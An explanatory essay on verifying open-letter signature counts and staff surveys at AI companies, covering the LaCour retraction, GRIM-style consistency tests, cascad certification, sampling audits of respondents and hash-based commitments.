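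Outsiders can also check most of the named entries by looking people up or writing to them. If an auditor contacted 59 named signatories at random and all of them confirmed that they had signed, the calculation used earlier for Anthropic's sample would put the share of false entries below about 5%, or 43 names. A well-known person, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, would presumably notice a forged signature in his name. A few of the entries counted as named are harder to trace, such as "Roon" at OpenAI and "Jun" at Google.

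An anonymous entry consists of the word "Anonymous" and an employer. It doesn't show how the organisers confirmed that the person works there, what proof they kept or who has seen it. A reader can't rule out that somebody signed both by name and anonymously. A Google employee who signed anonymously can't tell which of several identical Google entries is hers, so she wouldn't notice if the organisers had lost her signature and invented another.

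The safest reading of 1,134 is therefore at least 867, plus 267 that readers have to take on the organisers' word. This uncertainty hardly matters for a letter whose influence comes largely from its senior signatories, but it matters more when a letter has fewer names.

| Letter | Signatures | Anonymous | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | more than 450 at one count | about half | about 225 |
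| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 at launch | 267 | 867 |

In "A Right to Warn", current and former staff of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns about AI risks. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signed anonymously. It listed the signatories' employers as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted eleven people from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The two reports probably differ because someone had worked at more than one company, in which case a count by employer depends on whether it includes past jobs.

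People who signed by name could lose a lot of money. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that one signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

The February 2026 letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged Google and OpenAI to refuse to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. When Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the letter had more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. Engadget wrote that all the signers "are verified as current employees". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) attributed the verification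 claim to the letter itself, and Lee (2026) wrote that the organisers had also invited former employees. The articles therefore give different impressions of who was eligible to sign and who had verified the signers.

Only 24% of the "Pacing the Frontier" signers were anonymous, compared with nearly half in the other two letters, plausibly because signing was safer. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly responded with approval. Staff might then worry more about being seen not to sign. The anonymous option partly protects those who don't sign, because a colleague whose name is missing may be one of the 267 anonymous signers.

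Lists of employees also go out of date. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, is on the July list as an Anthropic employee. Nolan (2026) reported his resignation in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, and put the number of employees on the letter at more than 1,300. Jasmine Wang, listed as an OpenAI employee, was one of three safety researchers the company fired around the start of October, according to Koch. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. The dispute is about internal email and contact with outside evaluators, not the letter. Two departures barely affect a total of 1,134, but if people still cite the letter after three years, it could be wrong about where many of its signers work, and putting a date next to the count would solve this.

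### Why a signature count is not a survey

Unlike a survey, an open letter doesn't go to a defined group of people or give them a way to say no. Someone who didn't sign may disagree with the letter, agree but fear the consequences, dislike one sentence, or never have heard of it.

In the running example, if 78 of the developer's 400 staff sign a letter calling for a delay, support among all 400 is at least 19.5%, provided the signers are real and sincere. It could be as high as 100%, because everyone else might agree without having signed. The survey also found 78 yeses, but it recorded 42 noes as well, which lowered the maximum to 89.5%. The reduction is only 10.5 percentage points because so few people answered. With a response rate of 90% and the same split, 234 people would say yes and 126 would say no, so support would be between 58.5% and 68.5%. A letter with 234 signatures would still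 be compatible with anything from 58.5% to 100%.

Outsiders often choose their own denominator, and it can be badly wrong. Lee compared the 176 Google signatures on the February letter with the company's workforce of about 187,000, which makes the signers roughly one employee in a thousand. Google's 191 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are a similar share. But many Google employees have little to do with AI, and a signature list doesn't show how many had the chance to sign. The number of staff who work on advanced models would be a better denominator, though it would still include people who never saw the letter.

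Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic's staff supplied 47% of the launch-day signatures and Google's 17%. The difference could reflect different opinions, but the letter may also have circulated more widely at Anthropic, or its chief executive's signature may have encouraged others to sign.

The totals also depend heavily on the date. The *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) site at one point listed 1,171 signatures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported more than 1,200, and the programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 by 2 August, an increase of 17% in five days. The February letter grew from a little over 200 signatures to nearly a thousand, the figure in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Staff opinion is unlikely to have changed so quickly. More people had heard of the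 letters and had time to sign.

Signers may also want different things. The Decoder pointed out that "Pacing the Frontier" does not call for a pause, but Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his public comment on its site that going slower would give humanity much-needed time. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, referred only to the "possible need" for ways to coordinate. Each counts as one signature, whereas a survey could have asked separately about building the tools, using them now, and using them if certain dangers appeared.

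The letters can still have served their purpose, because their organisers were not trying to estimate a percentage. Axios quoted the February letter as saying that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Schulman likewise said that his letter helped establish common knowledge, meaning that people would know what their colleagues think and know that their colleagues know it too. A few hundred credible names can achieve that at a company of any size. But it is a mistake to cite the number of signatures as the share of insiders who are worried.

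### The work-email check

Organisers usually confirm that an unnamed signer works at a company by sending a code or link to the signer's work email address and asking them to enter the code or click the link. This shows that somebody could read a mailbox at the company that day. It excludes most outsiders and limits repeat signatures, because most people have one work address.

The email check has gaps. Contractors and interns may have the same kind of address as permanent staff. Former employees no longer have a work address, so a letter that accepts them needs other proof, such as an old payslip. Some mail systems let one person receive messages at several variants of an address, and an organiser who doesn't recognise the variants can count that person more than once. An employer could also sabotage a letter or survey by creating addresses for people who don't exist, all of which would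 pass the check.

The greater worry for an anonymous signer is the organiser's record, which links each signature to an email address that usually contains the signer's name. As with any confidential survey, keeping the record puts signers at risk, but deleting it rules out a later audit.

The organiser could replace each address with a scrambled code, but would need to mix in a secret number, as in a commitment, so that the employer can't compute the codes for its own staff. If the organiser uses the same secret for every address while the letter is open, repeated addresses get the same code and can still be detected. The organiser can destroy the secret when the letter closes.

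The employer runs the mail server, so it also has a copy of the evidence, which the letter's organisers can't delete. It can see that a message from them reached an employee at 14:32, and it can usually read the message. The message doesn't prove that the employee signed, since a prankster could have entered their address, but most employees would still not want to have to explain it to their manager. If an auditor wrote to the 267 anonymous signers at their work addresses to ask whether they had signed, the employer's server would record those messages too. It would be safer for the organisers to ask signers for a personal address as well and give the auditor only that one, though this would make the organisers' own file more sensitive.

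Blind, an app where professionals post anonymously, has long relied on this check. New users give a work email address, and the app then shows their employer next to their posts but hides their names. Blind said it kept address verification separate from accounts and posts, so that even its own staff could not trace a post to an address. In December 2018, TechCrunch reported that Blind had left a database open on the internet without a password, and that some records contained users' work addresses in readable form. The reporter found no posts attached to addresses, but he did find addresses beside the ID numbers of members who had not yet posted. Those numbers could have identified the members once they posted. Even if the design was sound, users depended on how Blind ran it. Cryptographic systems such as ANONIZE try to reduce that dependence by letting people prove, without giving a name,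 that they are entitled to answer once.

A work-email check also can't make the respondents representative. In Blind's July 2026 survey of 1,552 workers in India, reported by Mint, 66% of those in AI and machine-learning roles expected a layoff or a significant cut in their team within three to six months. The respondents were Blind users who chose to answer, and people who fear for their jobs may have more reason both to use Blind and to answer. Some company figures could also rest on very few answers, since the minimum was ten. At the software firm Zoho, 9% of respondents expected cuts, which could mean one person out of eleven. If so, the 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to about 41%, even with a random sample. The figure at Salesforce was 81%, so the two companies probably do differ, but the exact percentages deserve little weight without the counts.

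### The claim that 82% stayed silent

Mousicos reports that 82% of the AI workers in the Movchan Agency's October 2026 survey said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting, and 54% said they had done so more than once. If everyone answered both questions, 28% had kept quiet exactly once.

Readers can't tell from the percentages how many people answered. The agency also reported that 72% would support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. The three figures of 82%, 54% and 72% could come from 41, 27 and 36 people out of 50, or from 4,100, 2,700 and 3,600 out of 5,000. With 50 randomly chosen respondents, the 95% range around 82% would be roughly 69% to 91%. That is still a clear majority, so a small sample alone would not overturn the claim.

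The survey's finding could be invalid because of who answered. "AI workers" might mean researchers at OpenAI, or it might include anyone who builds chatbots for an insurance company. If the agency recruited people through an open link, it has all the same problems with impostors as AIWI. If it used a commercial panel, whose members earn small payments for completing surveys, some of them may have falsely claimed to work in AI to qualify.

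The question was also broad enough to make a high figure easy to reach, because it covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. An engineer who once kept quiet in front of her boss about a wrong date in a demo could truthfully say yes, and she would be counted in the headline figure among those who stayed silent on safety. Most people in most industries have probably held back a criticism in a meeting at some point. The figure would be more informative if the agency had asked about safety alone and set a time limit, such as the past year. It could also have asked software engineers who don't work on AI the same question, to show whether silence is more common in AI.

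## The LaCour study: a retracted survey whose raw records could not be inspected

If the agency behind the 82% figure had released its answers without names, readers could have tested them in several ways. In May 2015, researchers ran such tests on the data file behind a celebrated political science study and concluded that its author, LaCour, had probably not collected the answers as he described. He replied that he had destroyed the original records to protect respondents' privacy, so nobody could inspect them to settle the matter.

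### The claimed experiment

In 2014, the journal Science published *When contact changes minds*, by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at UCLA, and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia. The paper reported a randomised trial of whether a single doorstep conversation could change voters' views on same-sex marriage. It described 41 canvassers, 22 of them gay, and measured the effect through a survey that supposedly seemed unrelated to the canvassing. A conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser reportedly made voters feel much warmer towards gay people for over a year.

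The paper's abstract gives a sample of 972 voters. The data file that LaCour posted online covered 11,948, most of whom had no contact with a canvasser. It contained their answers over several waves to a question about same-sex marriage, on a five-point scale, and to a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100.

Green never examined the original survey records. He did not have approval from his own university's ethics board for the study, so he worked only with the cleaned files LaCour gave him. Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) quotes him as calling this failure to verify the originals "a serious mistake". Bartlett's *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (2015) reports that Alex Coppock, a Columbia graduate student, went through the analysis code and found it sound. Both men were in effect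 checking the tabulation, which can be correct even if the survey answers are invented.

### What the critics found

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and wanted to extend it. They launched a pilot on 6 May 2015, but far fewer people agreed to take part than they expected. LaCour had reported that over 12% of invited voters joined the survey and that nearly 90% of those answered again later. To learn how he had done it, Broockman and Kalla contacted the survey firm they believed had done the work. The firm said it did not know the project, had never employed the person they asked for and could not have done much of the recruitment the paper described.

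The two went back to the data file and brought in Peter Aronow, a statistician. Four days after the call, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) published *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, which listed eight problems.

The irregularity they considered most compelling was a close match between the first wave of thermometer scores and an older national survey, the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP). They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of people in each dataset who gave each score from 0 to 100 or a lower one, and reports the largest gap. The largest gap was 0.9 percentage points. If both sets of scores came from the same population, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 48% of the time. Three other national surveys differed from LaCour's file by 25 to 28 points, and even the Californians within CCAP differed by 6. LaCour had described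 two separate, non-random samples from Los Angeles County, which should not have matched each other or the whole country so closely.

The later waves were too regular. People asked to rate their feelings on a thermometer scale often choose 50, and 231 of 1,203 people in one control group (19%) did so in the first wave, but only 34 of 1,039 (3%) did in the second. The number who answered exactly 0 rose from one to 38. Scores usually vary a good deal when the same person answers twice, but the correlation between these two waves was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. None of the group's 3,160 later answers differed from the first score by much more than a small random change drawn from a bell curve would produce.

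Broockman and colleagues then showed how someone could have produced such a file. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 points to the CCAP scores, then set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 100 to 100. The simulated scores were statistically indistinguishable from LaCour's third wave. This procedure also explains both oddities in the later waves, because the noise moves people off 50 and pushes low scores below 0, which are then reset to 0 and pile up there.

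The critics wrote that no single irregularity was conclusive. They considered whether LaCour had posted the wrong file by accident, perhaps one simulated for a class. To test this, they recalculated one of the paper's main results from the file and got exactly the published estimate of 6.8 points. Their copy of CCAP lacked the question on same-sex marriage, so they could not test the other half of the data in the same way.

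### LaCour's reply and the retraction

LaCour published a 23-page reply on 29 May. According to iMediaEthics, a journalism ethics site, he wrote in it that the raw data had been "destroyed due to privacy/confidentiality requirements" after collection ended in January 2014. He also refused to give Green the respondents' contact details, again citing university policy, and accused his critics of demanding confidential information they had no right to.

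The policy does not seem to have required the deletion LaCour described. Bartlett followed the link in the reply and found that UCLA asked researchers to destroy identifiers, such as names, but not survey answers. LaCour had earlier told Green that he deleted the data by accident. The survey platform, Qualtrics, would have shown when surveys were sent and completed, but the screenshots LaCour posted left this out. Sources connected to UCLA told Bartlett that, after the accusations, LaCour borrowed two colleagues' logins and set up survey panels on their accounts, apparently to make it look as if the study had taken place.

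*Science* had retracted the paper the day before the reply appeared. The notice, *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015), gives two main reasons. LaCour had claimed to pay respondents cash, but his attorney confirmed that he had not. His statement about who funded the work was also false. The notice adds that independent researchers had found statistical irregularities and that LaCour had not produced the original data. The journal's press statement, quoted in iMediaEthics' *Science Retracts Same-Sex Marriage Study* (2015), lists the missing data as a third key reason, because without the data nobody could verify or dispel the concerns. The notice does not say that LaCour made up the answers, and it records that he disagreed with the retraction.

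LaCour accepted some of the charges. He apologised for misrepresenting the payments and funding, admitted that one of the grants he had named did not exist, and said he had raffled Apple products to respondents instead of paying them. He still maintained that the survey had taken place. He argued that Broockman and colleagues had used the wrong CCAP variable and then altered it to improve the match, that their pilot had failed because they recruited people differently, and that an independent experiment had reproduced his main finding.

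LaCour's argument about CCAP is weak. The critics had disclosed that they replaced missing answers with 50, which they called the usual convention. This changes only the number of people who score 50, so it can't create a match along the rest of the scale. Even if they picked the wrong variable, LaCour would still need to explain why two samples from Los Angeles matched it. The strange regularity of the later waves doesn't depend on CCAP.

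The argument about replication may be true, but it doesn't show that the survey took place, because an invented survey can still give a correct answer. Broockman and Kalla themselves later found that ten-minute doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people, and Kalla told Retraction Watch that they had since run at least nine or ten replications on various issues. LaCour's conclusion may therefore have been roughly right.

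The evidence that LaCour fabricated the data is strong, but without the original records, fabrication remains an inference from the posted file and his conduct.

### Checks that needed no names

The critics did not need to identify any respondents. They asked the vendor whether it had done the work, tried the method themselves and compared the posted scores with other surveys. Reporters asked the supposed funders whether they had paid for the study. Once LaCour had posted the file, none of this required his cooperation, which is why Broockman said a decade later that "the hero here is open data". CCAP was not generally available, and the critics found a copy only by luck, because another researcher had posted it with an unrelated paper.

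Checking for duplicate rows can also be done without respondents' names. The review *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025; a different Green) describes how three young researchers noticed many repeated rows in the files of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist. An investigation later found that he had fabricated data for 55 of his publications and ten of his students' theses.

Missing records also hampered the investigation of Dirk Smeesters, another psychologist in the review. His results fitted his predictions suspiciously well, and the standard deviations he reported, which measure how widely answers spread around each average, were too similar. In 100,000 simulations of honest sampling, such similarity arose only 0.021% of the time. Investigators wanted to know whether he had invented the data or only omitted some of it, but he said the data had been lost when his home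 computer failed.

Deletion therefore makes it hard to tell an honest surveyor from a dishonest one. Surveyors can have good reasons to delete data, especially when an employer might obtain a file of names. But they can announce a date for destroying the names, keep the answers, and lock the records in advance so that nobody can change them later. This gives them a much better reply to accusations than mentioning the deletion only after someone asks for the data.

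### The GRIM test

A reader can sometimes show that a published figure is wrong without seeing any records. Nick Brown and James Heathers described a way to do this in *The GRIM Test* (2017). GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

A reported percentage must correspond to a whole number of people. If 16 people answer a yes/no question, the share who say yes must be a multiple of 6.25%. Eleven yeses make 68.75% and twelve make 75%, so "70% of 16" is impossible unless the surveyor rounded very coarsely. Averages work the same way. Crone and Green give the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7. Their total must be a whole number, so the average can be 174/25 = 6.96 or 175/25 = 7.00, but not 6.98.

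Brown and Heathers applied the test to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 contained figures they could test. Of those, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had more than one. They requested the data behind 21 articles, and Crone and Green report that contact about nine papers led to corrections.

Because failures are this common, most are probably mistakes rather than fraud. A surveyor may have divided by the wrong number or forgotten that some people skipped a question. If only ten of the 16 answered, 70% is seven out of ten. Weighting some answers more heavily to make the sample more representative also produces shares that fail the test, as does adding random noise to protect respondents.

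The test loses power as the sample grows, because the possible values move closer together. With 16 people, only 17 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 are possible, so someone who picked a percentage at random would fail about 83% of the time. With 50 people, they would fail about half the time. With 100 or more, every whole percentage is possible, so nobody fails. Reporting percentages to an extra decimal place restores some of the power.

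A careful fabricator passes the GRIM test at any sample size, either by deciding that 11 of the 16 respondents said yes and dividing correctly, or by inventing a complete file and calculating the averages from it. GRIM would therefore have been useless against LaCour's file even if the file had been small.

Readers can also work backwards from reported percentages to estimate a missing sample size. The Movchan Agency's survey of AI workers produced figures of 82%, 54% and 72%. If the same people answered all three questions and the agency rounded to the nearest whole number without weighting, at least 39 people must have answered, because no smaller group can produce all three percentages.

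Related tests use more of the published information. One called SPRITE searches for sets of individual answers that would produce a reported average and standard deviation. Its creators applied it to a Cornell Food and Brand Lab study of how many carrots young children ate, and the results suggested that some children must have eaten at least 46. *Statistical heartburn* examined four of the lab's papers on pizza and showed that outsiders can find many such errors without the original data. Benford's law, which describes how often numbers begin with each digit, is less suitable because it works best on sets of at least 250 numbers that range from very small to very large, and staff surveys rarely produce such data.

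### Testing the staff survey

A sceptic who sees only "65% of 120" in the running example can do very little to check it. The figure equals exactly 78 people, but with 120 respondents any whole percentage matches some possible count after rounding. If the surveyor had printed 65.4%, the sceptic could object, because 78 yeses make 65.0% and 79 make 65.8%.

A breakdown by office makes the result easier to check. Suppose the surveyor reports 70% of 60 people in one office, 61% of 36 in a second and 58% of 24 in a third. The only counts that fit are 42, 22 and 14, which add up to 78, as they should. A figure of 60% for the third office would be impossible, since 14 of 24 is 58% and 15 of 24 is 63%. But breakdowns into small groups, which are the easiest to check, are also the most dangerous to publish because they can reveal more about individuals.

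The sceptic can also check the survey without asking about anyone's answers. Twenty randomly chosen staff could say whether they received an invitation. With the surveyor's permission, the survey platform could confirm the dates and the number of completed forms. If the platform counted 156 and the surveyor published 120, someone would have to explain the other 36.

How much more a sceptic can check with 120 nameless records depends on what each record contains. If each is a single yes or no, an invented file with 78 yeses looks just like a real one, although the order of the answers adds a little information. In random order, 78 yeses and 42 noes form about 56 unbroken runs of the same answer, and usually between 46 and 65. People who invent answers by hand tend to switch too often, so 75 runs would be suspicious, but a fabricator who shuffled the answers by computer would pass this test.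 Publishing the answers in order of arrival is also risky, because an employer could match that order with its network logs to identify respondents.

| How someone cheated | Published table only | 120 nameless records |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor prints 78 when the records hold 68 | Detectable only if a breakdown doesn't add up | Detectable by adding up the answers |
| Surveyor invents all 120 answers | Detectable only if the arithmetic is careless | Sometimes detectable if there are many questions |
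| Surveyor turns 18 noes into yeses | Not detectable | Sometimes detectable if other answers clash |
| One employee answers eleven times | Not detectable | Sometimes detectable if the eleven records look alike |
| Twenty outsiders pose as staff | Not detectable | Rarely detectable |
| Surveyor deletes 36 noes | Not detectable | Rarely detectable |

The last row is the most worrying for a staff survey. LaCour's critics were looking for invented answers, and they could compare thousands of scores on a 101-point scale over several waves. A surveyor who deletes 36 noes leaves 120 genuine answers, with the normal quirks of real people. Outsiders sometimes catch omissions. Adolph, Ainsley and Cansunar (2026), in *Irregularities in Perez Brower (2024), “Reframing Gendered Issues”*, re-examined the data from two survey experiments and found that the original analysis had left out a control group.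 They could find this because the control group was still in the data they had, whereas a deleted answer would not be.

Longer surveys are harder to fake. Ten questions with five options each allow almost 9.8 million combinations of answers, so a fabricator has to imitate the correlations between answers, and copied rows stand out more. Identical rows don't always mean fraud, since bored respondents may tick the middle box for every question. But the extra answers in a longer survey also help an employer work out who gave them. A surveyor may therefore have good reason to show such detailed records only to an auditor.

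## Certification by an auditor who may see the records: cascad

A surveyor can show its records to one trusted outsider who publishes only a verdict, much as accountants read a company's books in private and tell the public only whether the accounts are sound. METR's review of Anthropic's survey did this only partly, since METR worked largely from summaries. The French agency cascad (Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data) goes further by offering the check as a regular service for research on confidential data.

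Two professors, Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin, founded cascad as a nonprofit in 2019. That July, a paper in *Science* described how it could certify results based on data about people's incomes, taxes or health. According to HEC Paris' *Launch of the world’s first public laboratory*, cascad needs the trust of data producers, who have to give it access, and of journals, which have to value its certificates.

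### How an outsider gets to see the records

Many of the records cascad uses are at CASD, France's Secure Data Access Centre. The national statistics institute created CASD in 2010 to let researchers analyse detailed files on people and companies. Removing names from such files offers little protection, because a few remaining details can often identify a company.

*The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)* (Gadouche, 2019), written by CASD's director, describes how researchers get access to the centre's data. A committee first checks that the project is genuine research. The researcher then attends a training session on confidentiality law, registers a fingerprint and receives a smart card and a small computer that connects only to CASD's servers. The researcher can analyse the data there but can't print, copy or download anything. For many kinds of data, CASD staff inspect the results before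 releasing them, but they check only that the results reveal nobody's information, not whether they are right.

A journal's reviewer who wanted to check a paper would need the same approval and training, which can take months, and Gadouche wrote that in practice no reviewer had found the time. A cascad reviewer is already accredited and can work for any journal. Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* cites a count of 134 articles based on CASD data in 91 journals. Without a shared reviewer, each journal would need its own access to check them.

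### From code to certificate

The researcher sends cascad the paper, all the code and a file that lists the datasets and software versions. CASD then opens a virtual machine, a simulated computer on its servers. *Data police force will help clean up research* (Pérignon and Hurlin, 2019) describes it as a clone of the machine the author used, with the same data and code. The reviewer reruns the code and compares the new tables with the published ones, number by number. For figures, the reviewer compares the shapes and positions of the curves. A report then lists every step, problem and discrepancy.

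Under the terms of the 2019 pilot, CASD closed the environment after each certification and archived the code and data in encrypted form for five years. If somebody challenged the result during that time, the code and data would still be available to inspect, unlike in LaCour's case.

The author receives a certificate, and the code and paper normally go into a public repository without the data. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, the process takes at most four weeks and cascad's work costs €500. CASD pays for the secure environment the first time and charges €2,000 for each later certification on the same project. If a journal requested the check, its editor decides whether any discrepancies matter. The agency promises its best efforts but accepts no liability if the results are not reproducible.

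Authors can also request a certificate before they submit a paper anywhere. The author then pays and receives the certificate, and could presumably keep quiet if the paper failed. A staff survey would need a stricter rule. The surveyor could announce the audit in advance and give the auditor the right to publish the verdict whatever it is.

### What the reruns have found

According to CASD, more than 30 certifications have used data it holds since the pilot began in April 2019. Pérignon wrote in 2024 that cascad had also done about 80 verifications for the journals of two economics associations, some of which used data that anyone could share. A version of Pérignon's CV from 2025 or later gives a total of more than 600 studies. All these counts come from the organisations and people who run the service.

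In an early check, in autumn 2020, the American Economic Association (AEA) asked cascad to rerun the analysis in one of its forthcoming papers, on French exporters, using the customs data at CASD. The economist Paul Piveteau had written the paper using customs records he had obtained from the authorities many years before. *When a reproducibility check turns into a replication exercise* (2021), by the AEA Data Editor, reports that the reviewer couldn't reproduce even the basic statistics, because the customs agency had given CASD a subtly different version of the data. Piveteau helped adapt his code, and most of it then ran. Some results changed, generally not by much, but one part of the analysis, on wood exporters, could not be repeated. He published these limits in an appendix, along with cascad's full report.

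The outcome was good for readers, but nobody could confirm the original figures from the original file. Piveteau's help also made the check less independent, which readers know only because he and the journal disclosed it. Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, a presentation on a proposed standard for such certificates, points out that a certificate may not reveal whether the author helped or whether the verifier changed the code.

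A larger test in 2021 involved 168 research teams, who had each answered the same six questions from the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad reran the teams' code on the raw data, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Teams with stronger coding skills did better, but the researchers' seniority made no apparent difference.

Such failures can usually be explained without misconduct, since missing files and programming errors are common. Counting 78 yeses among 120 answers is much simpler than analysing 720 million transactions, but surveyors often do more than count. They may weight answers or remove suspected impostors, as AIWI does, and an auditor who reran those steps from the raw answers could report how many people each rule had excluded. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* suggests that statistical offices could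 have their published figures certified in a similar way.

### A correct calculation from invented answers

A rerun checks only the tabulation. Pérignon (2023), in *The role of third-party verification in research reproducibility*, says that verifiers do not check whether authors manipulated or fabricated their data. LaCour's paper might well have passed a rerun, since his critics could reproduce one of its main results from his data file.

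This gap matters less at CASD because researchers there usually analyse records that a government body collected, so they would have to corrupt the source to fake a result. The surveyor in the running example both collects the answers and announces the total, so the auditor can't assume the file is genuine.

Pérignon suggests giving verifiers access to the raw data on online survey platforms. That could reveal deleted forms, but a surveyor could also fill in fake forms, which the platform would record as normal responses.

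Respondents could instead send their answers straight to an independent data centre. Vilhuber notes that such centres have no stake in any particular paper. The surveyor might not need to see the answers at all. *Reproducibility With Confidential Data (2023)* describes how BPLIM, a research unit at Portugal's central bank, gives outside researchers an altered version of its data. They write their code on that version, and BPLIM's staff then run it on the real records. A surveyor who worked this way would have to choose most of the rules for excluding answers before seeing their effect on the result. Someone would still have to check that the respondents were real, because impostors could send answers to the data centre.

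### Calling a sample of respondents

The most direct check is to ask the people who supposedly answered. The surveyor would need to run a confidential survey, with a name beside each answer, and tell respondents from the start that an auditor might contact them. The auditor would draw some of the 120 records at random, call those people, and ask whether they took part and what they said. It is better to ask before reading out the recorded answer, because some people will agree with whatever they hear.

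The auditor should take phone numbers from the roster rather than the surveyor's file, since a surveyor who invented a record could give an accomplice's number for it. If the auditor asks the employer for everyone's number, the request doesn't reveal to the employer who is in the sample.

Suppose that 6 of the 120 records are fake. The chance that the first record drawn is genuine is 114/120. If it is, the chance for the second is 113/119, and so on. The chance that 47 draws all miss the fakes is

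114/120 × 113/119 × … × 68/74 ≈ 0.047

The auditor therefore has a 95.3% chance of finding at least one fake in 47 draws. With 46 draws the chance is 94.9%, so 47 is the smallest number that reaches 95%.

Calling 47 people is a lot of work for a survey of 120, but a fraud of six records barely changes the result. Larger frauds are easier to catch:

| Invented yes answers among the 120 | Result among the genuine answers | Records to check for a 95% chance of meeting a fake |
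|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 of 119 (65%) | 114 |
| 6 | 72 of 114 (63%) | 47 |
| 18 | 60 of 102 (59%) | 18 |
| 36 | 42 of 84 (50%) | 9 |

A surveyor can distort the result more by altering real answers than by inventing new ones. Changing 18 noes to yeses makes an even split look like 65% yes. An auditor who checks 18 records has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of these changes. An auditor who checks 47 would miss them all about once in 20,000 audits.

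To find deleted answers, the auditor would also have to call some of the 280 staff who supposedly did not answer the survey. If the surveyor had deleted 36 people's answers, 21 calls would give a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them, provided that everyone called picked up and told the truth.

A mismatch does not prove fraud, because people forget what they ticked or change their minds, and some may deny having criticised their employer when a stranger asks. An auditor who finds one mismatch should look into the circumstances and draw more records before accusing anyone.

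### Refusals

Some people will not take the call. If 12 of the 47 refuse and the other 35 confirm their answers, the audit is weaker even if the refusals have nothing to do with fraud. If six of the 120 records are fake, 35 completed checks have about an 88% chance of including at least one fake.

Replacing the 12 with other respondents until 47 have confirmed works if fake records are no more likely than genuine ones to end in a refusal. That is doubtful, because a surveyor who invents an answer could put it under the name of someone who has left the company or never returns calls. If all six fakes were like this, the auditor could keep replacing refusals and never find a fake.

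The auditor should therefore publish the refusals separately, reporting 35 confirmed, none contradicted and 12 unresolved. Readers can then see that up to 26% of the sample might be false, although most of the 12 are probably busy or cautious. Offering several ways to reply, including a personal phone outside working hours, would reduce the number of unresolved cases. Pressuring people would reduce it too, but would be a poor way to treat respondents who had been promised confidentiality.

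### The auditor's list of names

The audit also creates a new risk for respondents, because the auditor ends up with a list of 47 names and answers that could leak even if the surveyor protected its own file perfectly. CASD's approach would help, as the auditor could work inside a secure environment, take out only the number of matches and mismatches, and destroy the list on a date announced in advance. After that date, however, nobody could check the auditor's work.

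The calls might also reveal who responded. If the auditor calls only people who answered the survey, any colleague who overhears a call learns that the person took part. If the auditor also calls some non-respondents, which the check for deleted answers already requires, the colleague can be less certain.

Two organisations could each hold part of the records. French researchers use a similar split to link two files about the same people. Gadouche explains that one trusted body holds a secret key that turns each person's national identification number into a code, and a second body uses the codes to join the files. In a staff survey, a university could hold the answers with a code beside each, while a law firm held the list matching codes to names. The auditor would ask the law firm for only the 47 names in the sample. An employer that wanted to link all 120 names to their answers would need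 both files.

### Preparing the records for the audit

Random sampling fails if the surveyor can change the file after learning which records the auditor has chosen. When the auditor asks for 47 records, the surveyor who turned 18 noes into yeses can restore the true answer in every altered record in the sample, and alter the same number of noes outside it to keep the total at 78. All 47 respondents then confirm their answers, and the auditor certifies a false result.

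The auditor could prevent this by first copying the whole file, but would then hold all 120 names. With commitments, the surveyor keeps the file but cannot change it without detection.

The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing even one letter gives a completely different code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character codes.

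Each commitment includes a different random number, called a salt. Without salts, the surveyor's list would contain one code 78 times and another 42 times, and anyone could hash the word "yes" on a laptop to see which code matched. The salt has to be long, because a four-digit salt has only 10,000 possible values, and a snooper could try each of them with "yes" and "no" in well under a second. A typical salt of 128 random bits has more than 10³⁸ possible values.

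The surveyor can combine the 120 codes into one using a *Merkle tree* instead of publishing them all. The surveyor hashes the codes in pairs, then repeats this with the resulting codes until a single code, the *root*, remains. The surveyor publishes the root and the number of records as soon as the survey closes, before announcing the results. The auditor draws the sample only after this publication, using something that neither side controls, such as the next national lottery numbers.

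### A tree with four records

Here is a tree for four respondents. The salts and codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| What the surveyor hashes | Input | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | yes, 7316 | a91c |
| Record 2 | no, 2048 | 5e07 |
| Record 3 | yes, 9921 | c3d8 |
| Record 4 | yes, 4470 | 17fb |
| Records 1 and 2 together | a91c, 5e07 | 60b2 |
| Records 3 and 4 together | c3d8, 17fb | e945 |
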